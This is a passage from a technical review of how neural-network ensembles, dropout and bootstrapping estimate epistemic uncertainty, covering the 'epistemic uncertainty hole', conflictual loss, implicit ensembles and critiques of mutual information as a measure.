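Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10. The average score on test images rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images, then fell as it grew further. With the smallest subsets, the score was too low, and it was also uninformative because images the ensemble classified correctly had much the same scores as images it got wrong.

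They then varied width and training-set size together, using simple networks with two hidden layers. On MNIST, the score fell with more data, as expected, but also with greater width. On CIFAR-10, they expected the highest scores for large networks with few examples, since such networks can fit the data in the most ways. They found low scores instead and named this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. The wider networks were somewhat more accurate, so poor training was not the reason. The hole also affected out-of-distribution detection. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, AUROC fell below 50% in this region, meaning that the unfamiliar images tended to have the lower scores. It also fell below 50% for small networks with plenty of data, which the hole does not explain. Large networks with plenty of data detected the unfamiliar images well.

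Fellaji and colleagues tested these observations systematically. They trained networks of five widths, from 128 and 64 units in the two hidden layers up to 2,048 and 1,024, on between 0.5% and 100% of the available training images. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, ensembles of ten networks, and evidential networks, which output a whole distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. They also combined dropout with label smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into every training label. The table shows, as percentages, how often the average score fell from one training set size to the next larger one, and how often it rose from one network width to the next wider one. SVHN is the dataset of house numbers.

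| Method | Data rule: MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Size rule: MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 88% | 92% | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 15% |

The percentages are based on 60 steps in data and 52 in width for each dataset, so deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 satisfied the data rule in 25 of 60 steps. The failures on width are more uniform. Every method satisfied the size rule in fewer than a fifth of the steps on every dataset, so random variation around a flat trend cannot explain these failures.

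### Whether only the posterior can be to blame

Fellaji and colleagues argue that mutual information computed from the exact posterior satisfies the data rule in expectation, so a network can violate the rule only if it approximates the posterior poorly. They attribute the poor approximation to the randomness of training, which leaves each network at one of many possible solutions.

But the theorem averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, whereas the networks learned from real labels. This difference matters if the coin really is the trick coin and lands heads every time. The modeller's score then climbs from 0.044 bits to 0.28 after five heads and falls to 0.041 after ten. The posterior is exact at every toss, and the model is well specified, since it includes the trick coin. The score rises because the modeller started out confident of something that the data contradict.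 A network whose prior makes image labels look like noise could behave the same way, with scores that start low, rise while the data overturn the prior, and then fall again. The ResNet-18 ensembles followed this pattern.

If the model is misspecified, the score may never settle, even when the posterior is exact. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two possibilities, that it lands heads 10% of the time or 90% of the time, and initially gives them equal probability. The score starts at 0.53 bits. Four heads in a row reduce it to 0.0004, and four tails after that bring it back to 0.53. As the tossing continues, the numbers of heads and tails will keep becoming equal, and each time the score will return to 0.53.

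Another problem is that Fellaji and colleagues estimated the theorem's expectation by averaging the score over the test images, whereas that expectation is over the labels that the new training examples might have received. Each enlarged training set supplies only one draw of those labels, and using more test images does not make up for this.

Elsewhere in the paper, they instead attribute the low scores with little data mostly to the prior or, equivalently, to regularisation. One of their comparisons supports this. Removing weight decay, which penalises large weights and corresponds to a Gaussian prior, raised the average score of the ordinary ensembles on CIFAR-10 from 0.102 to 0.156, although those ensembles still broke both rules.

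The size rule has less theory behind it. It holds exactly in Fellaji and colleagues' example of linear regression with k uncorrelated features. If each coefficient has prior variance σ₀², the noise has variance σ² and there are n training examples, the epistemic variance is

k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

which rises with k and falls with n. For other models they have only an inequality that averages over many possible smaller models, weighted by their posterior probability, and they concede that it is of little use for comparing a model with one particular smaller version of itself.

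An exact posterior can break the size rule. Suppose a small model has two equally probable settings, which predict heads with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and neither fits the data well. Its score is 0.53 bits. A larger model has an extra parameter, and the settings that use it explain the data far better, take 99% of the posterior and predict heads with a probability of 0.9. Its score is only 0.013 bits. The score falls because the data favour one prediction over the other only when the extra parameter is included.

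Adding parameters also does not necessarily add hypotheses. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not the function it computes. Much of a larger network's extra parameter space therefore consists of duplicates of the same functions, which do not raise the mutual information score.

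Experiments that change the approximation but keep the architecture and data the same give stronger evidence than the violations, which do not prove that the approximation is at fault. Rosso and colleagues trained four ResNets with 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They used two methods: Monte Carlo dropout and IVON, an optimiser that fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights during training. The score rose with network size under IVON, as the size rule requires, but not under Monte Carlo dropout. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and the two methods also differed in optimiser and length of training. Even so, the direction of the trend depended on how they trained and sampled the networks, so at least one of the two trends must differ from the exact posterior's.

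The same holds for data. In most of their experiments the score fell roughly as a power law as the training set grew, including for a tiny network that they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Dropout ResNets on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern under ordinary gradient descent. But when Rosso and colleagues added sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss, the score rose with more data. The training method alone can therefore cause a violation of the data rule, although any given violation may have other causes.

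The randomness of training is a less convincing explanation for the failure of the size rule. Random differences between training runs would normally make networks disagree more, and it isn't clear why they would make wide networks agree so consistently. Fellaji and colleagues themselves write that the exact reasons for this are still unknown.

### Training networks to disagree

Fellaji and colleagues also proposed a remedy, in which each network of an ensemble leans towards a class of its own. For ten classes they train ten networks, and the network assigned to class c minimises

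−Σ [ ln p(y | x, θ) + λ ln p(c | x, θ) ]

where the sum runs over the training examples (x, y). With their choice of λ = 0.05, this has the same effect as adding one false example of class c for every 20 real examples. They call it the conflictual loss. Where the data say little about an input, each network drifts towards its own class, and the ensemble disagrees.

The resulting ensembles obeyed the data rule in 97% to 100% of steps and the size rule in 96% to 100%. The next table compares them with ordinary ensembles, with results averaged over all widths and training-set sizes. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing for MNIST, CIFAR-10 images for SVHN, and SVHN images for CIFAR-10.

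| Dataset | Average score, ordinary → conflictual | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.014 → 0.245 | 88.3% → 86.2% | 93.4% → 93.2% |
| SVHN | 0.079 → 0.427 | 77.2% → 78.2% | 82.6% → 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.102 → 0.507 | 69.1% → 74.2% | 74.8% → 74.1% |

The average score rose by a factor of 5 to 17, while the AUROC values moved by about five points at most. Detection of unfamiliar inputs improved clearly on CIFAR-10, changed little on SVHN and worsened on MNIST. Detection of errors worsened on all three datasets, though by less than a point on two of them. The level of the score thus changed much more than its ranking of inputs. The averaged predictions, however, improved on all three datasets as measured by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, for example, it fell from 0.589 to 0.528.

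The conflictual loss resembles a prior that expects disagreement, but it scales differently with the data. A prior adds a single term to the loss, outside the sum over examples, so its influence fades as the data accumulate. The conflictual term is inside the sum and grows with the data, with 50 false examples for 1,000 real ones and 2,000 for 40,000. With no data, the sum is empty and the loss favours no class, although Fellaji and colleagues wanted disagreement to be greatest in that case.

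With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network for class c learns the true class probabilities, but with λ added to the probability of class c and every probability then divided by 1 + λ. If an image certainly shows a cat, the "cat" network gives that class a probability of 1, while each of the other nine gives it about 0.95 and puts the rest on its own class. The mutual information is then 0.14 bits, and more data cannot lower it, whereas the exact posterior of a well-specified model would bring it to zero. The conflictual loss therefore neither repairs the approximation to the original posterior nor produces the posterior for another fixed prior.

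In the same limit, the averaged prediction under the conflictual loss is the same as the prediction every network would give under label smoothing that mixes in 4.8% of the uniform distribution. The score is 0.14 bits under the conflictual loss but zero under label smoothing, because all the networks agree. Since the forecasts are identical, no test of forecasting accuracy could show which score is right. Satisfying the two rules can't show it either, because the number of weights divided by the number of training examples satisfies both perfectly but gives every input the same score.

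### Kirsch's explanation: networks that average internally

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a rival explanation for the low scores of large networks. It starts from what happens to an ensemble when someone divides its members into groups, averages the predictions within each group and treats each group as a single model. The chain rule gives

I(Y; network) = I(Y; group) + I(Y; network | group)

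The total disagreement among networks is the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. Someone who sees only the group averages can measure only the disagreement between groups.

Four networks gave "cat" the probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 for the same photograph, and their mutual information is 0.62 bits. The networks can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and the mutual information between the pairs' average predictions depends on the division. Pairing 0.95 with 0.05 and 0.90 with 0.10 makes both averages 0.5, so the score is zero. Pairing 0.95 with 0.10 and 0.90 with 0.05 gives 0.002 bits. Most of the disagreement remains only when the two networks that favour "cat" are paired, which gives 0.616 bits. The overall prediction is 0.5 in every case, and the choice of pairs adds no information about the photograph.

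Kirsch did this with 24 Wide-ResNet-28-1 networks trained on CIFAR-10. (One caption calls them ResNet-50, but this is probably a slip, since the main text and appendix both say Wide-ResNet-28-1.) He grouped them as 24 single networks, 12 pairs, 8 groups of three and so on, up to 2 groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the scores on SVHN images became concentrated near zero. The small-spread formula predicts that if the networks are divided into S groups at random, the expected score between groups is (S − 1)/23 of the score for all 24 networks, or 48% for 12 pairs and 4% for 2 groups of twelve.

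The AUROC for telling SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images declined slowly as the groups grew. Kirsch calls the decline modest but large enough to separate the best detection methods from simple baselines. Part of the decline may be noise, since a score from two groups rests on only two samples. Kirsch found a similar collapse in ensembles of random forests, each of which averages many decision trees, so the effect of grouping is not limited to neural networks.

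He hypothesizes that a single wide network already acts as an ensemble. Its layers add up the contributions of many units, and vision networks often also average over regions of the image. If these internal components disagree but the network outputs only their average, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles. Its score then measures the disagreement between the networks' averages but misses the disagreement inside each network.

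To look for this effect, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST at different widths. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and Kirsch multiplied both numbers by the same factor to get each wider version. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

| Width | Mean score, MNIST | Mean score, Fashion-MNIST | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
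| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% |
| ×128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

Accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%, and detection improved slightly even though scores fell on both datasets. The score fell by about three quarters on familiar digits and by about half on clothing, so clothing went from scoring about 6 times as high as digits to about 11 times as high. A threshold set on the narrow network would still miss many more pictures of clothing if applied to the widest one.

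The score for clothing also stopped falling. It was the same at 32 and 128 times the original width, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse towards zero. Kirsch links his hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, where he writes that networks from all random starts converge to the same function. He calls the link speculative. But in the usual form of that theory, the random starting function does not vanish, and trained networks still differ on inputs far from the training data. Under exact Bayesian inference with the usual scaling of the prior, an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process, and its predictions also stay uncertain away from the data. Width alone therefore should not drive an exact score to zero, and if it drove an approximate score to zero, the approximation would be at fault after all.

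If the hypothesis is right, the hidden disagreement should be recoverable from a single network. Kirsch searched an MNIST network of width ×64 for ten sets of masks, each of which defines a sub-model by keeping only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The search rewarded masks that differed from one another and sub-models that still fitted the training data. The ten sub-models produced scores nearly as high as those of ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

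The recovered disagreement is hard to interpret because the search for differences could have created it instead of uncovering it, much as the conflictual loss creates disagreement by design. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with internal averaging but do not prove it.

A second method needs no search. Many vision networks classify an image by averaging over a grid of regions just before the output, and removing that step gives a separate prediction for each region. Kirsch applied this to four pretrained networks and tested whether disagreement between regions could identify unreliable predictions. He describes the results as mixed, and the best number of regions varied with the network and the metric. Each region also covers a different part of the picture, so the predictions may differ even when every weight in the network is right, for example if one region contains a dog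 and another contains grass.

### Replications in newer and larger models

Several groups have since confirmed that scores often shrink in larger networks. Christensen and colleagues found that their larger image classifiers had lower scores and lower average entropies than the smaller ones, but were more accurate and better at detecting held-out classes. This matches Kirsch's result on MNIST with a more modern architecture. The average entropy often detected the held-out classes better than the score did. Rosso and colleagues found that scores fell slowly as vision transformers grew larger under Monte Carlo dropout.

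Low scores can also occur at ordinary sizes. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, by passing information between neighbouring nodes. In ensembles of five, the mutual information score rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. The researchers averaged the members' weights into one network to check whether the members had reached the same solution, and this network generally performed worse than a single member. The members therefore had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

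Vieira and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. They prove that if predictions vary smoothly across the graph and fit the labelled nodes, disagreement on the other nodes has an upper bound. The proof does not depend on how the weights came to vary, so the bound would also apply to an exact posterior whose predictions were equally smooth. Low disagreement could therefore be the correct result of a prior that favours smooth functions.

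One of their results nevertheless suggests that the approximation is at fault. They predicted traffic speeds on a road network and scored the forecasts by average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. A five-member ensemble scored 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a constant forecast that ignored the location. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network, trained by variational inference, scored 1.32. They had to make the Bayesian network smaller to train it, and because the task is regression, the uncertainty was a variance instead of mutual information. Still, the result shows that the architecture allowed better uncertainty estimates than the ensemble provided.

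Evidence from language models raises doubts about the size rule itself. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared the disagreement between language models with their reducible loss, the part of their prediction error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Its main measure of disagreement was a close relative of mutual information, and mutual information followed similar trends. In the fits for public model families, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by 24% to 37% and reducible loss by 36% to 51%.

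On these figures, larger models disagree less at least partly because they are less wrong. The size rule leaves this out because it concerns only how widely the posterior spreads within a model. The score cannot measure errors that all members of an ensemble share. As language models grow, these shared errors shrink faster than the disagreement does, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the models' total error. Nobody knows exactly how well a perfect predictor of text would do, so it is uncertain how fast that share grows, and some plausible estimates make the growth small.

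Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much the disagreement depends on how the ensemble is built. They trained small character-level models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately on the same remaining text in different orders. According to the fitted curve, models that separate halfway through lose about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent runs. When the members shared most of their training and then differed only in small trainable add-ons to the weights, a common way to save computation, the disagreement was a further two to four times lower. The architecture was the same in each comparison, so these reductions came from how the ensemble sampled its members. They affect any method that looks for alternative explanations only near one trained network.

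## The view that ensembles already come close enough

If approximate posteriors are unreliable, mutual information could instead be estimated by retraining a network on randomly reweighted versions of its training data. Jain and Bates (2025) do this in *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators*, later retitled *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They prove that the estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow, under conditions that deep networks do not meet. They also find that an ordinary deep ensemble reproduces most of the estimate. If both results carry over to deep networks, an ensemble already gives roughly the mutual information that an exact posterior would give.

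### The score when data are plentiful

The argument starts from a formula for the score of one input after n training examples:

I ≈ (1/2n) Σ σ_k² / p_k

Here p_k is the true probability of class k for that input, and σ_k²/n approximates the posterior variance of the predicted probability of class k. The formula is the large-data version of the small-spread expansion. The quantity σ_k² depends on how much the prediction changes with each parameter and on the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much one training example reveals about the parameters on average.

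With two classes, the formula becomes the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p). Suppose the true probability p of "cat" is 0.5 for one image and 0.95 for another, and the predictions for both have a standard deviation of 0.02. The scores are 0.0008 and 0.0042 nats, so the image with the more certain answer scores about five times as high. Jain and Bates consider this sensible because, if the outcome is nearly certain but the predictions still vary, more data should remove most of the uncertainty.

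This comparison assumes that both images have the same spread of probabilities, which is not always realistic. If their log-odds have the same small spread instead, the confident image scores only about a fifth as high as the ambiguous one. For a coin, the two effects cancel, so the leading term is 1/(2n) nats whatever the bias. The formula therefore doesn't imply that confident inputs generally score higher.

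### Retraining on reweighted data

The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate how much a result would change if someone collected the data again. Since fresh data are usually unavailable, the method uses random variations of the existing data. Jain and Bates apply this method.

1. Give every training example a random weight, drawn so that the weights sum to one and all combinations of weights are equally likely.
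2. Train a model on the weighted data by minimising −Σ w_i ln p(y_i | x_i, θ), where w_i is the weight of example i.
3. Repeat both steps B times with new weights.
4. Treat the B models as if they were samples from the posterior, and compute the score from them.

Efron's original bootstrap draws n examples with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of a large dataset each time. Jain and Bates expected continuous weights to harm accuracy less, because the network still trains on every example. Their theorem covers both versions.

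The bootstrap has an exact formula for the coin. The best-fitting probability of heads is the total weight on the heads, which follows a Beta(h, t) distribution after h heads and t tails. The bootstrap score is 0.085 bits after four heads and four tails, and 0.0090 bits after forty of each. With a flat prior, the Bayesian score is 0.81 times the bootstrap score after eight tosses and 0.98 times after eighty. For the modeller who trusts coins to be roughly fair, the ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.80.

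According to the theorem, this ratio tends to one for every test input. The proof relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a classical result that the posterior of a well-behaved model becomes a narrow normal distribution whose shape doesn't depend on the prior. The bootstrapped parameters approach a normal distribution of the same shape, so both scores have the same leading term. In a simulation with a logistic regression model that had only two parameters, 100 bootstrapped models gave nearly the same scores as 100 samples from the exact posterior.

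With little data, the bootstrap and Bayesian scores can differ substantially. If a coin has landed heads four times and never tails, every reweighting of the data gives heads a probability of 1, so the bootstrap score is zero. With a flat prior, the Bayesian score is 0.10 bits, because the prior keeps tails possible even though the data contain none.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses twelve formal assumptions. Their main content is as follows.

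- The model is well specified.
- The parameters are identifiable, which means that enough data would distinguish the true setting from every other.
- Predictions change smoothly with the parameters, and the Fisher information has an inverse.
- The prior gives positive density to the true setting.
- Training comes very close to the best fit, on the original data and on each reweighted version.
- The predictions vary little enough, under the posterior and under the bootstrap, for their variances to converge.

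Deep networks aren't identifiable, since reordering their hidden units leaves the function unchanged. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, adds that when a network has more units than the true function needs, one unit's contribution can be split among several in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction. The Fisher information then has no inverse, so σ_k² is undefined and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't apply. Practitioners also use weight decay and stop training early, so they don't aim for the best fit. Jain and Bates themselves write that nobody would expect deep networks to be correctly specified or identifiable.

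The conclusion can still hold when the assumptions fail. Suppose a coin's probability of heads depends only on the sum of two parameters. The data can never determine each parameter separately, but they determine the sum, so the mutual information still shrinks as usual. Rügamer found the same behaviour in small networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data grew, the variance of the weights stayed constant while the predictions converged to the true function.

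Rügamer also identifies a case in which a deep ensemble has the same distribution as the exact posterior. The network must have exactly as many units as the true function needs, and the data must be unlimited. The posterior and the ensemble then both give equal probability to every reordering of one solution's units. But those reorderings all make the same predictions, so mutual information is zero. The match therefore doesn't show that ensembles estimate mutual information accurately with limited data, which is when people need the estimates.

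### Random seeds and resampled data

Two networks in the bootstrap can differ because they learned from different weights on the data or because they had different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Jain and Bates separate these two causes. Let p_bs be the prediction from reweighting b and seed s, and let p̄_b be the average over seeds. Then

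resampling part = H(E_b[p̄_b]) − E_b[H(p̄_b)]

seed part = E_b[H(p̄_b) − E_s[H(p_bs)]]

and the two parts add up to the bootstrap score. This is the same identity that Kirsch applied to groups of networks, with each reweighted dataset as a group. Suppose two seeds give "cat" the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 under one reweighting, and 0.7 and 0.3 under another. The resampling part is 0.03 bits and the seed part is 0.13 bits. A deep ensemble, which uses different seeds but always the original data, can estimate only the seed part.

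Jain and Bates compared these quantities in four experiments. On CIFAR-10, they trained an ensemble of ten networks on the full data and ten more on each of ten reweighted versions. The other three experiments followed the same design, using ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, skin-lesion images from the ISIC collection, and news articles from the AG News dataset. The table gives the average performance of single networks, as AUROC for ISIC and as accuracy for the rest.

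| Dataset | Model | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83% | 80% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 55% | 51% |
| ISIC | Two-layer network on features from a trained ResNet-50 | 81% | 79% |
| AG News | Fine-tuned TinyBERT, a small language model | 94% | 93% |

The seed part was larger than the resampling part in every experiment. The resampling part was 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part, judging by the slopes of fitted lines. The ensemble's score was 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part, and the rank correlation between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

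These slopes also give a rough estimate, calculated here from the reported results, of how much of the whole bootstrap score an ensemble captures. The lowest recovery and the largest resampling part give 0.83 / 1.55, or 54%, while the most favourable combination gives 0.94 / 1.21, or 78%. These extremes may not come from the same dataset, so the real range may be narrower.

The true share may also be somewhat higher, because averaging over only ten seeds leaves some seed noise in each p̄_b, which the formula includes in the resampling part. By the small-spread formula, this noise adds about 0.1 to the ratio of the resampling part to the seed part. That ratio was about 0.2 on CIFAR-10, so its true value may be nearer 0.1.

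A shortfall of 22% to 46% would matter for a fixed threshold, but it wouldn't change a ranking if it were the same for every input. The high rank correlations don't show that it is the same, because they compare the ensemble with only the seed part of the bootstrap score.

In another experiment, on the SVHN house numbers, Jain and Bates tested whether reweighting imitates fresh data. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on each of ten separate sets of 50,000 images, and on each of ten reweighted versions of another set. For each test image, they measured how much the ensembles' averaged predictions varied. The variation across reweighted sets was slightly smaller than the variation across fresh sets, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86. Disagreement within a single ensemble matched the variation across fresh sets less well and was often much larger. This disagreement measures how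 much individual networks differ, but a user who acts on the averaged prediction may want to know how much that average would change with new data.

### Whether training randomness reflects missing data

If most of the score comes from random seeds, it may reflect the training procedure more than missing data. In logistic regression on ordinary data, for example, the loss has a single minimum, so fully trained models are identical whatever their seeds. An ensemble of them gives every input a score of zero, even after very few examples, although the exact posterior gives a positive score. A deep ensemble would therefore have failed completely in the simulation where Jain and Bates found close agreement between the bootstrap and the posterior.

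Under the theorem's assumptions, every successful training run approaches the same best fit, so the seed part must shrink faster than the resampling part as the data grow. In the experiments, however, the seed part was larger. Either the assumptions fail for these networks or the datasets are too small for the large-data formula, and in both cases the theorem doesn't show that the bootstrap score is close to the Bayesian one. The four experiments don't show this either, because they compare ensembles with the bootstrap and not with an exact posterior.

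Jain and Bates answer that ensembles capture the dominant part of an estimator that is asymptotically equivalent to the Bayesian score. They recognise that a guarantee for unlimited data can seem meaningless for a measure of missing data, so they point to a test in active learning, where labels are scarce. Starting with 20 labelled MNIST images, they added up to 300 more, one at a time, always choosing the image with the highest score. Five bootstrapped networks, a five-member ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes performed similarly, and all did much better than random choice. This shows that ensemble scores are useful with few data. But the task depends only on which image ranks highest, and the three approximations did about equally well, so the results are little evidence of which one is closest to the exact score.

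Disagreement between networks trained with different random seeds can also indirectly indicate missing data, because the seed influences a network's answer where the data don't determine it. This disagreement should shrink as the training set grows. Sebastián Jiménez, Mira Jürgens and Willem Waegeman observed such a decline in *Position* when they increased a synthetic training set from 50 to 500 examples.

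In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied how well disagreement within an ensemble tracks missing data. They used random feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. When such a model has more features than training examples and little or no regularisation, the average of infinitely many models equals a single infinitely wide one. The variance among the models is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one. They conclude that this variance measures how the prediction would change with a larger model, which is not a standard notion of uncertainty.

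In one special case it is also a Bayesian measure, up to a constant factor. If the random features are Gaussian, the variance at an input x is

r²(x) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

where D is the number of features, N is the number of training examples and ‖h‖² measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model's fit. The factor r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as that process does. The level can still be far off. With 100 training examples, increasing the number of features from 201 to 1,101 divides the ensemble's variance by ten but leaves r²(x) unchanged. This resembles the low scores of wide networks, although here the approximation is clearly responsible.

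With more realistic features, even the ranking can differ. Dern and colleagues compared the two measures using six training points and 200 features of the kind that ReLU networks compute, and found that the measures differed substantially across the input range. The theory covers regression and models whose trained weights start at zero, so it leaves out the fact that real networks start from different functions, which can add to their disagreement.

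### Errors that ensembles miss

Jiménez and colleagues judge ensembles by a broader standard than the exact Bayesian score. They count everything that separates a prediction from the true distribution, apart from chance in the outcome, as epistemic, and divide it into five sources:

- Approximation error arises when no setting of the model matches the truth.
- Estimation bias is a systematic error from limited data and from regularisation.
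- Data uncertainty is the variation that a different training set would cause.
- Procedural uncertainty is the variation from random seeds.
- Distributional uncertainty arises when test inputs come from a different distribution.

They argue that a deep ensemble represents only procedural uncertainty.

To measure data and procedural uncertainty together, they trained networks on many datasets with several seeds each and called the resulting spread of predictions the reference distribution. They applied this to predicting the durations of New York taxi trips, dividing about 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and training five networks on each. The task is regression, so they measured uncertainty as a variance. The differences they report imply an average variance of 0.0129 for the reference distribution, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave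 0.0083.

The ensemble thus captured about 86% of the procedural part and 64% of the total. Both figures lie within the ranges that Jain and Bates found, 83% to 94% for the seed part and 54% to 78% for the whole bootstrap score. The two groups largely agree about what an ensemble measures, but Jain and Bates use the recovery of the dominant part to explain why ensembles work, while Jiménez and colleagues treat the missing part as a reason for caution in high-stakes decisions.

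The shortfall was larger on synthetic data, where Jiménez and colleagues could draw as many fresh datasets as they wanted. They used 20, with ten seeds each. With 100 training examples, the ensemble's variance was 0.007, or 17% of the reference variance of 0.041. With 500 examples, it was 0.004, or 31% of the reference variance of 0.013. The ensemble's omission of data uncertainty may not explain all of the shortfall, because procedural uncertainty was larger than data uncertainty at almost every point.

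Bootstrapping did not close the gap. With each member trained on a bootstrap sample of 60% of the data, the ensemble gave variances of 0.006 and 0.003 on the synthetic task, slightly below those of the ordinary ensemble. On the taxi data, the two ensembles had almost equal variances. One would expect more disagreement from the bootstrapped networks, since they differed in both data and seeds. Jiménez and colleagues point out that resampling cannot go beyond the examples in the dataset and is only approximate when the data are limited.

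Reweighting the data does not reveal bias that the ensemble members share either. On the synthetic task, the ensemble's average deviation from the true function was 0.147 with 100 examples and still 0.100 with 500. Across the methods tested, this bias was often larger than the epistemic estimate and largely uncorrelated with it, so a simple rescaling of the estimate could not account for the bias. The assumptions of Jain and Bates's theorem exclude such errors.

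Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. Treating estimates as lower bounds suits ensembles better than some other methods, which can overestimate it. With 100 examples, their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Laplace models gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2, far above the reference value of 0.041. They say such Bayesian methods give high estimates because the methods fail to learn the underlying function.

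## The view that the measure falls short even with an exact posterior

The arguments so far compare a network's score with the one an exact posterior would give. Two groups of researchers question the exact score itself. Wimmer and colleagues object that it measures conflict rather than ignorance. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat it as a fallible forecast of what more data would achieve. If either group is right, a better approximation to the posterior would not be enough to make the measure reliable.

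### Six properties and three counterexamples

Wimmer and colleagues leave the network aside and start from a belief about the class probabilities of a single input. With two classes, this is the same as a belief about the bias of a coin. They ask a measure of uncertainty to have six properties:

- Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the belief puts all its probability on one bias.
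- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief, which treats every bias as equally probable.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty rise, or at least do not fall, when the belief spreads out around the same mean.
- Aleatoric and total uncertainty rise, or at least do not fall, when the belief moves closer to even odds and keeps its shape.
- Epistemic uncertainty stays the same when the belief moves and keeps its shape.

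Under mutual information, a uniform belief about a coin's probability of heads scores 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits of its total entropy count as aleatoric. An even split between "always heads" and "always tails" scores 1 bit, the maximum. Wimmer and colleagues think the uniform belief should score higher, because someone with the split belief already knows that the coin always lands the same way, while someone with the uniform belief supposedly knows nothing. They also object that the total entropy is 1 bit for both beliefs. It depends only on the mean of the belief, so it does not reflect how concentrated the belief is.

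The score also changes when a belief shifts without becoming wider or narrower. Wimmer and colleagues report scores of 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly over biases from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. The 0.08 is probably an error, since the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043. Their objection still holds in a weaker form, because the scores differ by about a tenth and the belief further from even odds has the higher one.

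They also state that mutual information lacks the spread property, but this appears to be a mistake. Entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities, so spreading a belief around a fixed mean lowers the average entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged. Mutual information must therefore rise. Their example compares an even split between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform belief, which has a different mean. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) finds that the small-spread approximation to mutual information has the spread property but, like exact mutual information, fails the requirements about the uniform belief and about moving a belief.

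### Which properties a user has reason to demand

The requirements about spread and about the uniform belief are in tension. Replacing each possible bias in the uniform belief with the result of one toss of a coin that has that bias gives an even split between "always heads" and "always tails". The mean stays at one half, so the split belief is a more spread-out version of the uniform one. If spreading must always raise epistemic uncertainty, the split belief has to score higher, and no measure can also give the uniform belief the highest score. If spreading only must not lower it, a measure that gives the uniform belief the highest score has to give the split belief the same score.

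In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) defend the high score of the split belief. Their version of the trick coin is a machine with a button that always lights up the same colour, either red or green. Nobody can predict the first result, but a single press reveals the colour. They argue that for a prediction, it matters how much the possible models differ in what they predict, not how many models are possible.

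Wimmer and colleagues agree with this reply that one outcome reveals everything about the coin under the split belief, so mutual information should be at its maximum. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong measure of ignorance.

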